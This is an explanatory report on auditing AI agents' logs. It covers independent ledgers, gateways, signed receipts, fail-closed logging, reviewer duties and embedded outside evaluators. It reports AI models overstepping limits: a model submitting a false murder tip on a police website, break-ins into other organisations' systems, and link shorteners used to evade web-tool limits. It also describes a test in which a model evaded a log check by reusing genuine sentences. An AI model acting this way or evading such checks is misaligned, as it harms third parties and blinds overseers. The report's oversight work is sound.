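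The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to plant fabrications that would escape detection. The program caught newly written text in all 65 attempts but missed repeated genuine sentences from the record in all 35, because it checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence. For an email agent, the equivalent would be using one genuine approval twice. A corrected version let each ledger entry match only one entry in the record. It stopped all 50 attempts in the next round but also wrongly flagged 2 of 21 clean records from one harness.

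Recording only the model's messages would not be enough. In 14 runs, the researchers had the harness change any failed test result to a pass before the model or the record received it. The false result then appeared in both the record and the ledger's copy of the messages. The log of programs revealed the change in all 11 runs where a test had failed, because it held the failure code returned by the test program.

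The ledger also has limits. The prompts that a harness writes can't be checked against a second source. The proxy doesn't record the final tool output of a run, which for an agent that finishes by sending an email is the mail server's reply. An operator who controls the ledger could also rewrite it, unless someone else holds a copy, as the model's provider did in this study. The study tested five coding harnesses on fourteen tasks of at most seven minutes each, so how well the ledger works on long office tasks is unknown.

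### Four ways to get better coverage

A ledger around the harness is one of several options, some of which create a second record while others block actions that have no record. The overheads in the table are of different kinds and were measured on different machines, so they show orders of magnitude and can't be used to rank the options.

| Method | Who writes the record | Measured cost | What can still go missing |
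|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger around the harness | Proxy and process monitor | At least 1.08 times the storage of the records it checks | Final tool outputs; anything its operator rewrites |
| Gateway | Component that carries the action | Median of 4 ms per request, in one gateway for language models | Actions that take another route; entries the gateway loses |
| Signed receipts | Service that receives the action | 0.45 ms to create, 0.28 ms to check, 467 bytes | Actions at services that issue none; false receipts; receipts nobody finds |
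| Record before action | Service that permits the action | About 45% of the service's time per decision | Actions that never ask permission |

#### Gateways

A gateway is a component that every action of a certain kind has to pass through, such as the insurance firm's mail gateway. The 4 milliseconds in the table come from Shaw's description of a gateway for requests to language models. That gateway handled more than 2,200 requests a second and delayed 99% of them by at most 11 milliseconds. The measured delay doesn't include the time needed to save a lasting record of each request. The gateway let requests through when logging failed, and its first logging queue silently lost data in production, so its log was incomplete even though it was independent of the agents. An auditor should therefore ask what the mail gateway does when its disk is full.

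The log also misses actions that bypass the gateway, such as a message that the agent sends through a website. For this reason, Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder doesn't aim for completeness. They suggest that special hardware could prove to outsiders that the gateway runs a known, unmodified program, but they haven't built this.

Closing the other routes is simpler. In their 84 runs with GPT-5.5, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging proxy, and no outside connection succeeded. The insurance firm could do the same by blocking the agent's access to everything except the mail gateway and a few approved systems. The auditor would then need evidence that the block was in force throughout March, such as the network rules and their change history.

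#### Receipts from the receiving service

The organisation at the other end of an action usually has no reason to protect the agent's operator. Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that it sign a receipt for each request it receives. Figuera's protocol, Sello, works as follows:

1. The agent presents an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The token issuer's signature prevents the agent from substituting another key.
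2. The service carries out the request or refuses it, then writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the reply, the result and the time.
3. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and sends it to a public log.
4. The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

Neither the agent nor its operator holds a key that could produce a false receipt. An owner can check 100,000 receipts in about 32 seconds. Figuera measured this on a laptop with a simulated public log, so the time excludes network delays.

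A dishonest service could still collude with the operator and sign a false receipt. If an action involved several services, a missing receipt from one of them would be suspicious, but a single email sent through one mail host can't be cross-checked this way. An agent's action produces no receipt unless it calls a participating service. Figuera reports that no service has adopted the protocol, so at present no agent action produces a receipt.

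A token's owner may also fail to find all of its receipts. The operator of the public log may return only ten of the twenty receipts it holds, and those ten will still pass every check. The log's search index may not cover the field that identifies the token, or the owner may search one log when the service used another. Figuera suggests three remedies, none of which is in Sello's first version: sending each receipt to several logs, downloading a whole log and searching it locally, or having the log sign a statement that its answer is complete.

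A receipt also contains only a hash of the request, so the insurance firm would still have to keep the original email.

#### No action before its record is safe

Some log entries are lost because a machine crashes before saving them. A program usually hands a new entry to the operating system, which writes it to disk a little later. If the program permits an action and the machine crashes before that write, the action goes ahead but its entry is lost. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, by Beshane (2026), states that a system can't guarantee its evidence will survive a crash if it answers before saving that evidence.

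Beshane's prototype lets its operator choose whether the system answers a request before or after saving the record, and each signed receipt shows whether the system had forced the record to disk. According to Shaw, the prototype handles about 27,000 requests a second if it answers first and about 240 if it saves each record first. The same choice arises with Sello, and Figuera recommends that services reply to the agent first and submit the receipt in the background.

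A system that blocks an action when it can't log it is called fail-closed. Shaw studied one in which an agent requests permission from a policy service before each tool call. The service saves its decision in a hash chain before responding. If it can't save the decision, it returns an error, and the agent's software blocks the call.

Shaw subjected the service to 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, a frozen database, a broken network and a full disk. Over 70 runs and 155,946 requests, a separate program compared the decisions each client received with the records in the chain. Each of the 125,112 decisions that clients received appeared in the chain exactly once. Shaw then repeated the database crash with a setting that makes the database confirm a record before it reaches the disk. Across five runs, seven decisions that clients had already received disappeared from the chains. Every chain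 still passed verification because it was shorter but otherwise intact.

The chain records decisions, and some of the actions it lists as allowed never happened. In 287 cases the service recorded a decision but the client got no answer, and in another 4,548 the answer arrived after the two seconds that the client's software normally waits. An auditor who counted each "allowed" entry as a sent email would overcount, and still needs the gateway's log to find out what was sent.

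Capacity is limited because each customer's entries have to join the chain one at a time. One customer could typically get about 58 decisions a second before delays grew too long, which is plenty for a claims department but perhaps not for thousands of agents. Saving to disk caused only a small part of the delay on Shaw's laptop. The unsafe setting raised capacity only to about 60 decisions a second, so the firm would gain almost nothing by giving up the guarantee. Putting the database far from the service slowed the system much more.

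Refusing to act also inconveniences users. While the database was down, the service refused nearly every request. A firm might accept this for emails to outsiders but not for every search. Shaw describes another system, Tracekit, that lets its operator choose which types of tool to block during a failure and which to let run. It then adds a signed note of the gap. The service Shaw tested lets calls run by default, so a buyer needs to check the setting as well as the feature.

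Shaw built both the service and the program that checked it. All the tests ran on one laptop and assumed an honest operator. A database administrator could have deleted the newest entries, sometimes several hundred, before a checkpoint covered them. The guarantee also covers only calls submitted for permission, which leaves the same gap as a gateway that an agent can bypass.

### Combining the methods

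The insurance firm could reasonably have the mail gateway check for a grant and save its log entry before releasing an email, so that a crash doesn't leave a sent email unrecorded. The firm would also block the agent's other routes to the outside so that the agent can't bypass the gateway. The authorization server would keep the grants, and the auditor would receive hourly checkpoints of both logs to guard against later rewriting. A manager who controls both systems could still create a false grant before the next checkpoint.

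The hospital's log is harder to check. An auditor can count the rejection letters because they pass through a mail gateway, but when a recruiter opens an application, nothing is sent outside the hospital, so no receiving service could sign a receipt. The best available second record may be the database's own access log, if the IT department keeps it and the recruitment team can't edit it. That log could show that someone's account fetched application A-5093 before the rejection letter went out.

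To protect personal data, Zhao recommends limiting a second record to the fields the decision rule needs, and restricting who can read it and how long the firm keeps it. Zhao also advises firms to match the two records routinely instead of waiting for a dispute. A mismatch found after a year may be impossible to explain, but if the insurance firm compares its logs every night, it can investigate a missing entry while the employee still remembers the email and the other systems still have their records.

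## Naming the reviewers and their duties

If the insurance firm compares its mail gateway's log with its grants every night, each morning it has a list of emails with no matching approval. Someone has to find out what happened to each email and stop the agent if necessary. Until someone does, the firm doesn't know whether it has kept its promise, however good the log is.

The law leaves log review largely unassigned. Articles 12 and 19 of the AI Act require logs, but neither requires anyone to read them. New log formats can have the same gap. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) proposes a signed record for each piece of work that coding agents complete. The record must name an accountable owner, but the list of human reviewers is optional. In the paper's example, the owner and the only reviewer are the same person. A firm that wants to block code without a recorded review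 would have to add that rule itself.

### A false tip that nobody noticed for ten weeks

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and falsely claimed to remember someone who matched the description. Anthropic had assigned the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The main dates come from ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

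| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | Claude submits the tip | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it | 72 |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

At least two records of the tip existed. Anthropic must have had one, because it discovered the tip nine days before it told the police. The police website had another. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026), the police searched the site's tip records once they knew what to look for, and found the submission marked as spam. It had never reached the investigators. Unlike most events in agent logs, this one was also recorded by an independent party, but for ten weeks neither record led anyone to the tip.

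The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the tip unacceptable. Neither news report gives a reason for the delay. Most of it came before the discovery, but the next nine days were also a long time to take to tell the police about false evidence in a murder case.

During part of this time, Anthropic was searching its logs to follow up four cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, describes a search of about 481 million transcripts (logs of individual runs) for signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that this search had flagged, and the company found no other cases as serious. It is unclear whether the Philadelphia run was among those transcripts. If it was, a reviewer looking for break-ins could easily have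 passed over a polite message on a public web form.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour: submitting a sensitive form on a real website, running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, getting at data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, and much less severe than the break-ins. It notified each government agency involved.

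Anthropic's main response was to cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. According to a summary on the Korean developer forum PyTorchKR (2026), access will stay off until the company has confirmed its security and monitoring measures. Anthropic also said publicly that it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely. These changes should prevent some false tips, but they don't determine how soon a person would notice the next one.

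Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. But the Philadelphia task required web access, so a classifier of this kind might not have blocked the tip.

Claude's instructions show why a reviewer needs precise questions. They barred it from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms. A reviewer who checked the run against them would have had to decide whether a false witness statement was "destructive". According to the PyTorchKR summary, Anthropic thinks that clearer limits in the tasks might have prevented some of the failures. A named reviewer might plausibly have found the tip sooner, but we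 can't tell from this case, since neither news report identifies anyone responsible for reading such runs.

### The terms of an appointment

A good appointment lets people check afterwards whether the reviewer did the job. The table is an invented example for the insurance firm, whose agent sends about 300 external emails each working day.

| Term | What the appointment fixes |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | Ines Moreau, compliance officer. Deputy: Tom Baxter, internal audit |
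| Independence | Reports to the chief risk officer, not to the claims director. Can read both logs but can't change them |
| Competence | Has found at least 18 of the 20 violations in a practice set of 100 invented cases. Can call on an engineer from outside the claims team |
| Questions | 1. Did each external email have an earlier grant for the same recipient and attachment? 2. If a policy check blocked an email, did an employee look at the rewritten version? 3. Does either log have gaps? |
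| Routine | Every working day: all mismatches from the nightly comparison (usually about 6) and 20 matched emails drawn at random |
| Triggers | A complaint from a recipient, a gap of more than ten minutes in either log, or a new version of the agent or the rule. Review starts within one working day |
| Time limits | Open each mismatch by noon and reach a verdict within three working days. Report a suspected leak of client data within two hours, and tell the client within two working days of confirming it |
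| Authority | May suspend the agent's access to the mail gateway without the claims director's consent. May take a dispute to the board's audit committee |
| Record of the review | Personal login. For each case: entries opened, question, verdict, reason, start and end times. Kept for two years |
| Checks on the reviewer | Four planted cases a month. A second reader for one closed case in ten |

The firm names one person because in a team of five, each member can assume that somebody else has looked at the logs. If it appoints an office instead, such as the compliance department, that office needs a rota that puts one person on duty each day.

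Moreau needs the authority to suspend the agent because it keeps working during the review. If she had to wait three days for the claims director's consent, the agent would send another 900 emails. She also needs permission to return the verdict "undecidable". A reviewer who may only pass or fail an email has to guess whenever a record is missing, and passing the email causes less trouble than failing it.

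Two time limits are necessary, one for finding a problem and one for telling the people it affects. The Philadelphia police complained about both.

The firm also has to free enough of Moreau's time for these checks. If a mismatch takes ten minutes to check and a matched email takes three, her daily routine takes two hours. If the agent sent 3,000 emails a day with the same share of mismatches, the mismatches alone would take ten hours a day. The firm would then have to appoint more reviewers or find out why so many emails lack a matching approval.

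### How drug makers review their records

The pharmaceutical industry has had to settle who reads computer records and how often. *Data Integrity and Compliance With Drug CGMP* (2018) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets its rules on good manufacturing practice. The FDA defines an audit trail as a computer-generated, time-stamped record of how people created, changed or deleted data. For a machine that measures the substances in a sample, the audit trail would include the user's name, the time of the run, the settings, and any reprocessing of the result.

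The FDA has the person who reviews a record also review its audit trail, the history of changes to it, rather than giving that job to a separate reviewer. Someone checking a paper notebook would likewise look at the crossed-out figures. The quality unit must review and approve all production and control records, including their audit trails, and its evaluation of the data is part of releasing a batch. For some activities, the rules also allow a direct supervisor to do the review.

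Where a regulation sets how often data must be reviewed, the company reviews the audit trail just as often, for example after each significant manufacturing step or before releasing a batch. Otherwise the company sets the frequency based on how critical the data is, what other controls exist and how an error would affect the product. It may review routine records, such as an instrument's operating status, less often.

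Several of these practices transfer well to AI systems.

| Practice in drug manufacturing | Equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Review the records before releasing the batch | The hospital reviews the log for a vacancy before it sends the rejection letters |
| Shared accounts may be used for viewing, but each review must be traceable to one person | Moreau signs in under her own name |
| People responsible for the content of records don't administer the system that holds them | The claims team's engineers can't alter the log or its settings |
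| Keep a test result even after a valid reason to disregard it, along with that reason | Keep the agent's blocked and repeated attempts |
| Don't test further samples until one passes | If a random draw of emails contains a violation, the reviewer can't replace it with a cleaner one |
| Investigate any suspected falsification formally, however the suspicion arose | If an employee mentions in a chat that someone edited the log, the firm opens a case and looks for the cause and the effects |

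The hospital can copy the first practice more easily than the insurance firm can. It can treat each vacancy as a batch and hold back the letters until someone has read the log. The claims agent sends emails all day, so most of its review has to happen after they are sent.

The biggest difference is volume. At one minute per transcript, a person working 1,600 hours a year would need about 5,000 years to read the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched, and 96 years to read the 9.2 million that went on to a second stage. A reviewer therefore has to work from samples and scanners, and is responsible for choosing what to search for as well as for reading the results.

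The entries differ too. The FDA's reviewers look mainly for changes to data, which should be exceptions in a well-run laboratory. An agent's log consists mostly of actions, any of which could be the violation even if nobody has edited anything. A written procedure also prescribes the steps of a laboratory test, but Kainan and Hershman point out that an agent given the same request twice may take different steps, so a reviewer can learn little from an unfamiliar sequence.

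The FDA's approach may not work as well in practice as on paper. The FDA wrote the guidance because its inspectors were finding a growing number of data integrity violations, some of which led to warning letters and import bans. Better inspections may explain part of the increase, but the violations occurred at companies whose records someone already had a legal duty to review.

### Who should do the reviewing

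The insurance firm could give the log review to the team that runs the agent, to its compliance or internal audit staff, or to an outside body.

| Reviewer | Knows best | May be tempted to overlook | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that runs the system | What the agent was doing and which odd entries are harmless | Its own mistakes, and shortcuts that help it meet its targets | Explaining entries, sorting mismatches, repairing gaps in the log |
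| Compliance or internal audit | The rule, its purpose and earlier breaches in the firm | Technical problems it doesn't understand, and findings that would embarrass the firm | Verdicts on the rule, escalation, checks on the team |
| Outside body | Practice elsewhere, and what a sceptical outsider will ask | Records that nobody mentions to it, and findings that could cost it the next contract | Claims made to the public, serious incidents, checks on the internal reviewers |

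The review needs the team's knowledge. When the gateway's log contains an email without a grant, an engineer may see at once that it was a test message from a new server, while compliance staff could take a day to find that out. But that engineer may have set up the server without permission. Moreau should therefore record the explanation under the engineer's name, check it against another record where she can, and give the verdict herself.

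Compliance and internal audit shouldn't always share the work. Compliance staff often help write the rule, so they may be slow to see that it doesn't work. If employees approve every email within two seconds, the rule may be at fault, and an internal auditor who didn't help write it is better placed to say so.

Small firms may not have this choice. A firm like Voroshilov's asset manager, with only a part-time compliance consultant, could have its engineers sort the mismatches each day and the consultant review their decisions each month. The consultant would have the right to be called in sooner if there were a complaint or a suspected leak.

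An outside reviewer can be useful before reading any log entries. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic says its staff noticed the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth break-in, from January. METR didn't find the incident, but having to give it a full set of records gave Anthropic a reason to check that the set was complete. An internal auditor who asked for the same files might have had the same effect. How much an outside body can find on its own depends on its access, even when its assessors work inside the company.

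### When review becomes a signature

Most of the mismatches Moreau reviews will be harmless. After a few hundred, she may start closing cases without reading them, particularly when her other work is late. Her review record would show a name, a time and a verdict for each case, and it would look much the same whether or not she had read the entries. An employee who approves emails out of habit creates the same problem one step earlier. Recording who verified a result, as the AI Act requires for biometric matches, doesn't solve this problem.

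The simplest precaution is to ask reviewers for something they can learn only from the entries, such as which field of the grant differs from the email, because they can tick a box marked "reviewed" without reading anything. As with the hospital's recruiters, the recorded times can reveal a rushed review, but a reviewer who took longer may still not have read the entries carefully.

#### Planted cases

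A planted case is an invented violation placed among the real ones to test whether the reviewer notices it. For example, Baxter in internal audit could prepare an email whose attachment has a different fingerprint from the approved file. In its guidance, the FDA expects companies to ensure that "the reliability of the review is proven". Planted cases, which the guidance doesn't mention, are one of the few ways to measure that reliability.

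Planted cases should go into the reviewer's list, never into the log. A false entry in the log would undermine the integrity that the hash chains and checkpoints protect, and an outside auditor might later treat it as real. Baxter should keep a dated list of the planted cases where Moreau can't see it, and subtract those cases from the totals at the end of the month. As soon as she reports one, he should tell her it was planted, so that she doesn't suspend the agent because of a made-up email.

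A few cases reveal very little. If Moreau noticed only half of all violations, she would still have a one in sixteen chance of finding all four in a given month:

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16

A perfect result after five months and twenty cases would be stronger evidence, but a reviewer who misses one violation in seven on average would still find all twenty about 5 per cent of the time. The firm should therefore combine a year of results before drawing conclusions about any one reviewer.

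A test that plants violations in the logs to check reviewers should count false alarms as well as missed violations. Otherwise, a reviewer could pass by flagging everything. Including some unusual but compliant cases among the planted ones would show whether a reviewer does this.

Another weakness of planted cases is that they test only for violations somebody thought of. If Baxter had designed tests for a reviewer of Claude's web sessions in June, he would probably have planted a purchase or a login, and might not have thought of a false murder tip.

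#### Second readings

A second reader can catch violations the first missed, including kinds nobody foresaw. The second reader must not know the first verdict, because agreeing with a colleague is easier than starting again. If each reader missed half of the violations and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only a quarter. In practice they will miss more, because a cleverly worded email that fools one reader is likely to fool the other. Even the panels of three in Dai and colleagues' study missed most of the altered records.

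Careful readers can disagree because people can read the same policy differently, as Im's labelling showed. Second readings therefore work best on narrow questions, such as whether a grant covers a recipient. Frequent disagreement on a broader question is a sign that the question needs rewriting.

Two organisations can also read the same log. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise and reported in August 2026 that in nine of 43 runs the model had gone beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared in October alongside AISI's independent report on the incident. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time, and Anthropic had trained the model. Either could have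 played down its own part if it had been the only reader, but that is harder when the other is about to publish its own account of the same runs.

The people who check the reviewers also need checking, but each step involves less work than the one before. Moreau looks at about 26 of the insurance firm's 300 daily emails, and a second reader looks at two or three of those. An outside auditor could go through a year's results from the planted cases and second readings in a day or two, then reread a few cases where the two readers disagreed.

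## Giving outside reviewers access

An outside auditor can't start checking Moreau's work until the insurance firm has agreed what the auditor may see. A promise of "full access to our logs" leaves open which period the auditor may review, who picks the entries and what the auditor may tell others afterwards.

### What an access agreement has to cover

Suppose the auditor will check the claim that a signed-in employee approved the recipient and attachment of each external email sent in October 2026 before it left the firm. The table lists the terms the firm and the auditor need to negotiate, with a made-up example of each.

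| Term | Version that would suit this claim |
|---|---|
| Logs and period | Gateway deliveries from 1 to 31 October. Grants from 24 September to 31 October, because an approval can come days before the email |
| Raw entries or summaries | Individual entries with the time, sending account, correlation identifier, recipient and attachment fingerprint. No email text |
| Queries and samples | The auditor writes the query, watches it run and draws any sample |
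| Help with interpretation | Schema versions, a map of where each system sends its records, and an engineer who answers questions within two days |
| Other writers | The supplier that runs the authorization server sends its entries straight to the auditor |
| Redaction | Client names and health details only. The auditor may say whether a redaction affected the verdict |
| Delay | Data within ten working days. The firm then has ten working days to correct errors in the draft report |
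| Publication | The claim, the verdict, its limits and any request that the firm refused. The firm has no veto |

Whoever writes a query decides what counts as an external email. The firm may prefer to run the queries itself because its engineers know the software, but an engineer who searches only the "To" line will miss an outsider in the "Cc" line. An auditor who sees only the results can't notice the mistake.

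An auditor needs an engineer's help because log entries can be ambiguous even with a schema. A delivery marked "deferred" may have gone out an hour later or not at all, and perhaps only the people who run the gateway know which.

### Access without a verdict

Suppose the firm skips this negotiation and tries to be generous instead. It gives the auditor a desk, a laptop, two days of interviews and the harness's complete log for October, which contains 6,600 external emails. Each entry shows that an employee clicked before the email was sent. The gateway team reports that the agent's account sent 6,604 emails that month. The firm's contract with the authorization server's supplier doesn't allow it to share the server's entries, so the auditor gets no records of grants.

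The four extra emails may be test messages, or they may have gone out without approval. A total can't show which. Even if the totals had matched, the clicks would still come from the agent's own software. The verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing records, which are the gateway's individual entries and the grants.

The firm could truthfully announce that an outside auditor had read every entry in its agent's log. But it would have disclosed thousands of confidential emails, and the auditor still couldn't judge compliance. Sharing only the five fields in the first table would have disclosed much less and probably given the auditor enough to decide.

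### Five routes to the logs

Reviewers outside an organisation can obtain its logs in several ways, which differ mainly in who can refuse.

| Reviewer | Basis for access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Competent authority | Reasoned request under Article 21 of the AI Act | Only logs that the provider controls; the authority must keep them confidential |
| Contracted auditor | Contract with the organisation under audit | The organisation pays and can narrow the scope |
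| Assessor working inside a company | Agreement that the company enters voluntarily | The company decides on requests for more access |
| Deployer | Supply contract with the provider | The same log may hold other customers' data |
| Expert in a lawsuit | Court order | Somebody has to sue first; the court may restrict use and publication |

An authority or a court can compel an organisation to produce records. The other three kinds of reviewer have only the access the organisation agreed to give them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that AI developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

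Deployers may overlook their own need for access. If a rejected nurse complains, the hospital needs the scores and the model version, which are on the provider's server. The AI Act's logging articles don't oblige the provider to give them to a customer. The hospital has the most bargaining power before it buys the program, so it could insist then on a monthly export of its own entries, with the schema and the right to pass both to an auditor. If the provider keeps all its customers' entries in one log, it will need to separate them first, which is easier to arrange before the system goes live.

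A court order gives the widest access, but it often comes years after the event, when the logs may be gone. An organisation that wants outsiders to believe an ordinary claim about a particular month will usually need a contracted auditor. Reviewers who work inside the company are well suited to questions that change as they learn more, because they can ask for another log or talk to the engineer who wrote an entry.

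### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators used to test a new AI model mostly in its final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, points out that some recent incidents arose much earlier in development, and that risk also depends on whether a company's monitors cover all its uses of a model. Apollo wants outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. It isn't neutral, because it hopes to do this work itself, but tests of a finished model can't show what an earlier version did inside the company.

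On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic wrote that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let evaluators see the evidence and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), gives more of the terms and reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks.

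A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The details below come mainly from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes OpenAI's and Apollo's terms at length. A rollout is the record of one attempt by a model at a task.

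| Assessor | What it may see | What it may publish | Do the terms name logs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams use them; staff may talk to METR as to colleagues | Its own assessments of risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance | Not in the reported terms |
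| Apollo at OpenAI | In the first stage: selected models, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, though not because a finding is unfavourable | Partly: flagged behaviour and records of changes to training |
| METR at OpenAI | Versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), with rollouts and monitoring records | Its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay | Yes: training and test rollouts, and "misalignment monitoring records" |
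| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, safety documents and many transcripts of earlier runs | A report on released models only, after OpenAI has requested any redactions | Yes: transcripts from training and test runs |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers | No |

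Because rollouts and transcripts are explicitly mentioned, METR and Transluce can ask for them by name. METR's wider access at Anthropic probably also includes such records, since risk assessment staff could hardly work without them. But if a dispute arose over a particular log, METR would have to rely on the general promise of access.

The logs named in OpenAI's terms mostly record how models behave in training, in tests and in use by OpenAI's own staff. They could help settle a claim about how OpenAI monitors its models, but they wouldn't help an auditor check whether a firm that uses one of those models obtained approval for its emails.

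#### What the agreements leave undecided

One of the claims Apollo will assess is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", where subversion means covertly working against the developers. To support this claim, Apollo would need evidence that the logs cover all internal use. The behaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged is only part of those logs and excludes any attempts the monitors missed. If Apollo can see only flagged behaviour in the second stage, it may be able to contradict the claim but not support it. Apollo also plans to examine whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, which should at least show how much the monitors could miss.

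Apollo's terms also let its staff talk to OpenAI's researchers, but they can't publish what they learn from these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they establish it independently. Moreau follows a similar rule when she checks engineers' explanations against another record. Apollo may also say that OpenAI declined an attestation and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the permission to explain such conditions "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement.

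Transluce has six weeks on site from early December, with staff whom OpenAI must approve. It can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish each request and whether OpenAI agreed to it. Other auditors could adopt this term with little burden on anyone. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs. Disputes can go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

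The restriction on publishing results about unreleased models matters more. Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI uses, and if the worst transcript comes from that model, the committee will learn of it but the public won't.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot is much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce itself calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise but welcomes it, because nobody forced OpenAI to start it and the assessors are credible. Mowshowitz is less sure about Goodfire's part, which resembles contract work for OpenAI.

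#### Whether anyone can check the assessor

METR's earlier work at Anthropic gives some idea of what deep access can produce. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the company's report and extensive non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the October terms give it. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

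METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, METR found no redacted information important to its conclusions. Readers cannot check this themselves.

After METR reported on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, the House of Commons committee on business and trade wanted to see what had been redacted, and its chair wrote to the company. In a reply of 4 December, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused to supply either the unredacted report or the omitted information, which was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

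EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who regards expertise and repeatable tests as important alongside access. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is in early talks to evaluate Anthropic. An outsider can't repeat a test on data that only the first assessor saw, but a second assessor with the same access could. Until one does, readers have to rely partly on METR's reputation and its record of disagreeing with Anthropic.

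### How much assurance the access can give

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit of a leading AI developer. The levels differ in how much the auditor accepts without checking. As an illustration, the last column of the table applies them to the insurance firm's much simpler case.

| Level | Auditor's position | Equivalent access to the email agent's records |
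|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about one system. The best current audits reach this level | Extracts from the log that the firm selects, and answers from its engineers |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers the company as a whole | Its own queries in the harness, gateway and grant logs, plus Moreau's review records |
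| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted across systems, processes and risks. Not yet feasible | Tests of whether an email could leave by a route that no log covers |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company. Not yet feasible | Records whose writers and keepers the firm can't influence |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the starting point for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the companies furthest ahead. Access should match the level and can include model internals, governance records and interviews. For the most sensitive material, they suggest that a few members of the audit team read it on site under a strict confidentiality agreement, or that an AI system summarise what the auditors can't see directly. An audit should also state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions should lapse when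 those conditions change.

An auditor of the insurance firm might get closer to the upper levels than an auditor of OpenAI can, because the firm's claim concerns one kind of event, which a second party may already record. An auditor of OpenAI would have to rule out deception across a company with thousands of staff and many unreleased models. Several of the paper's authors work for prospective auditors, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, and would benefit if its recommendations were adopted.

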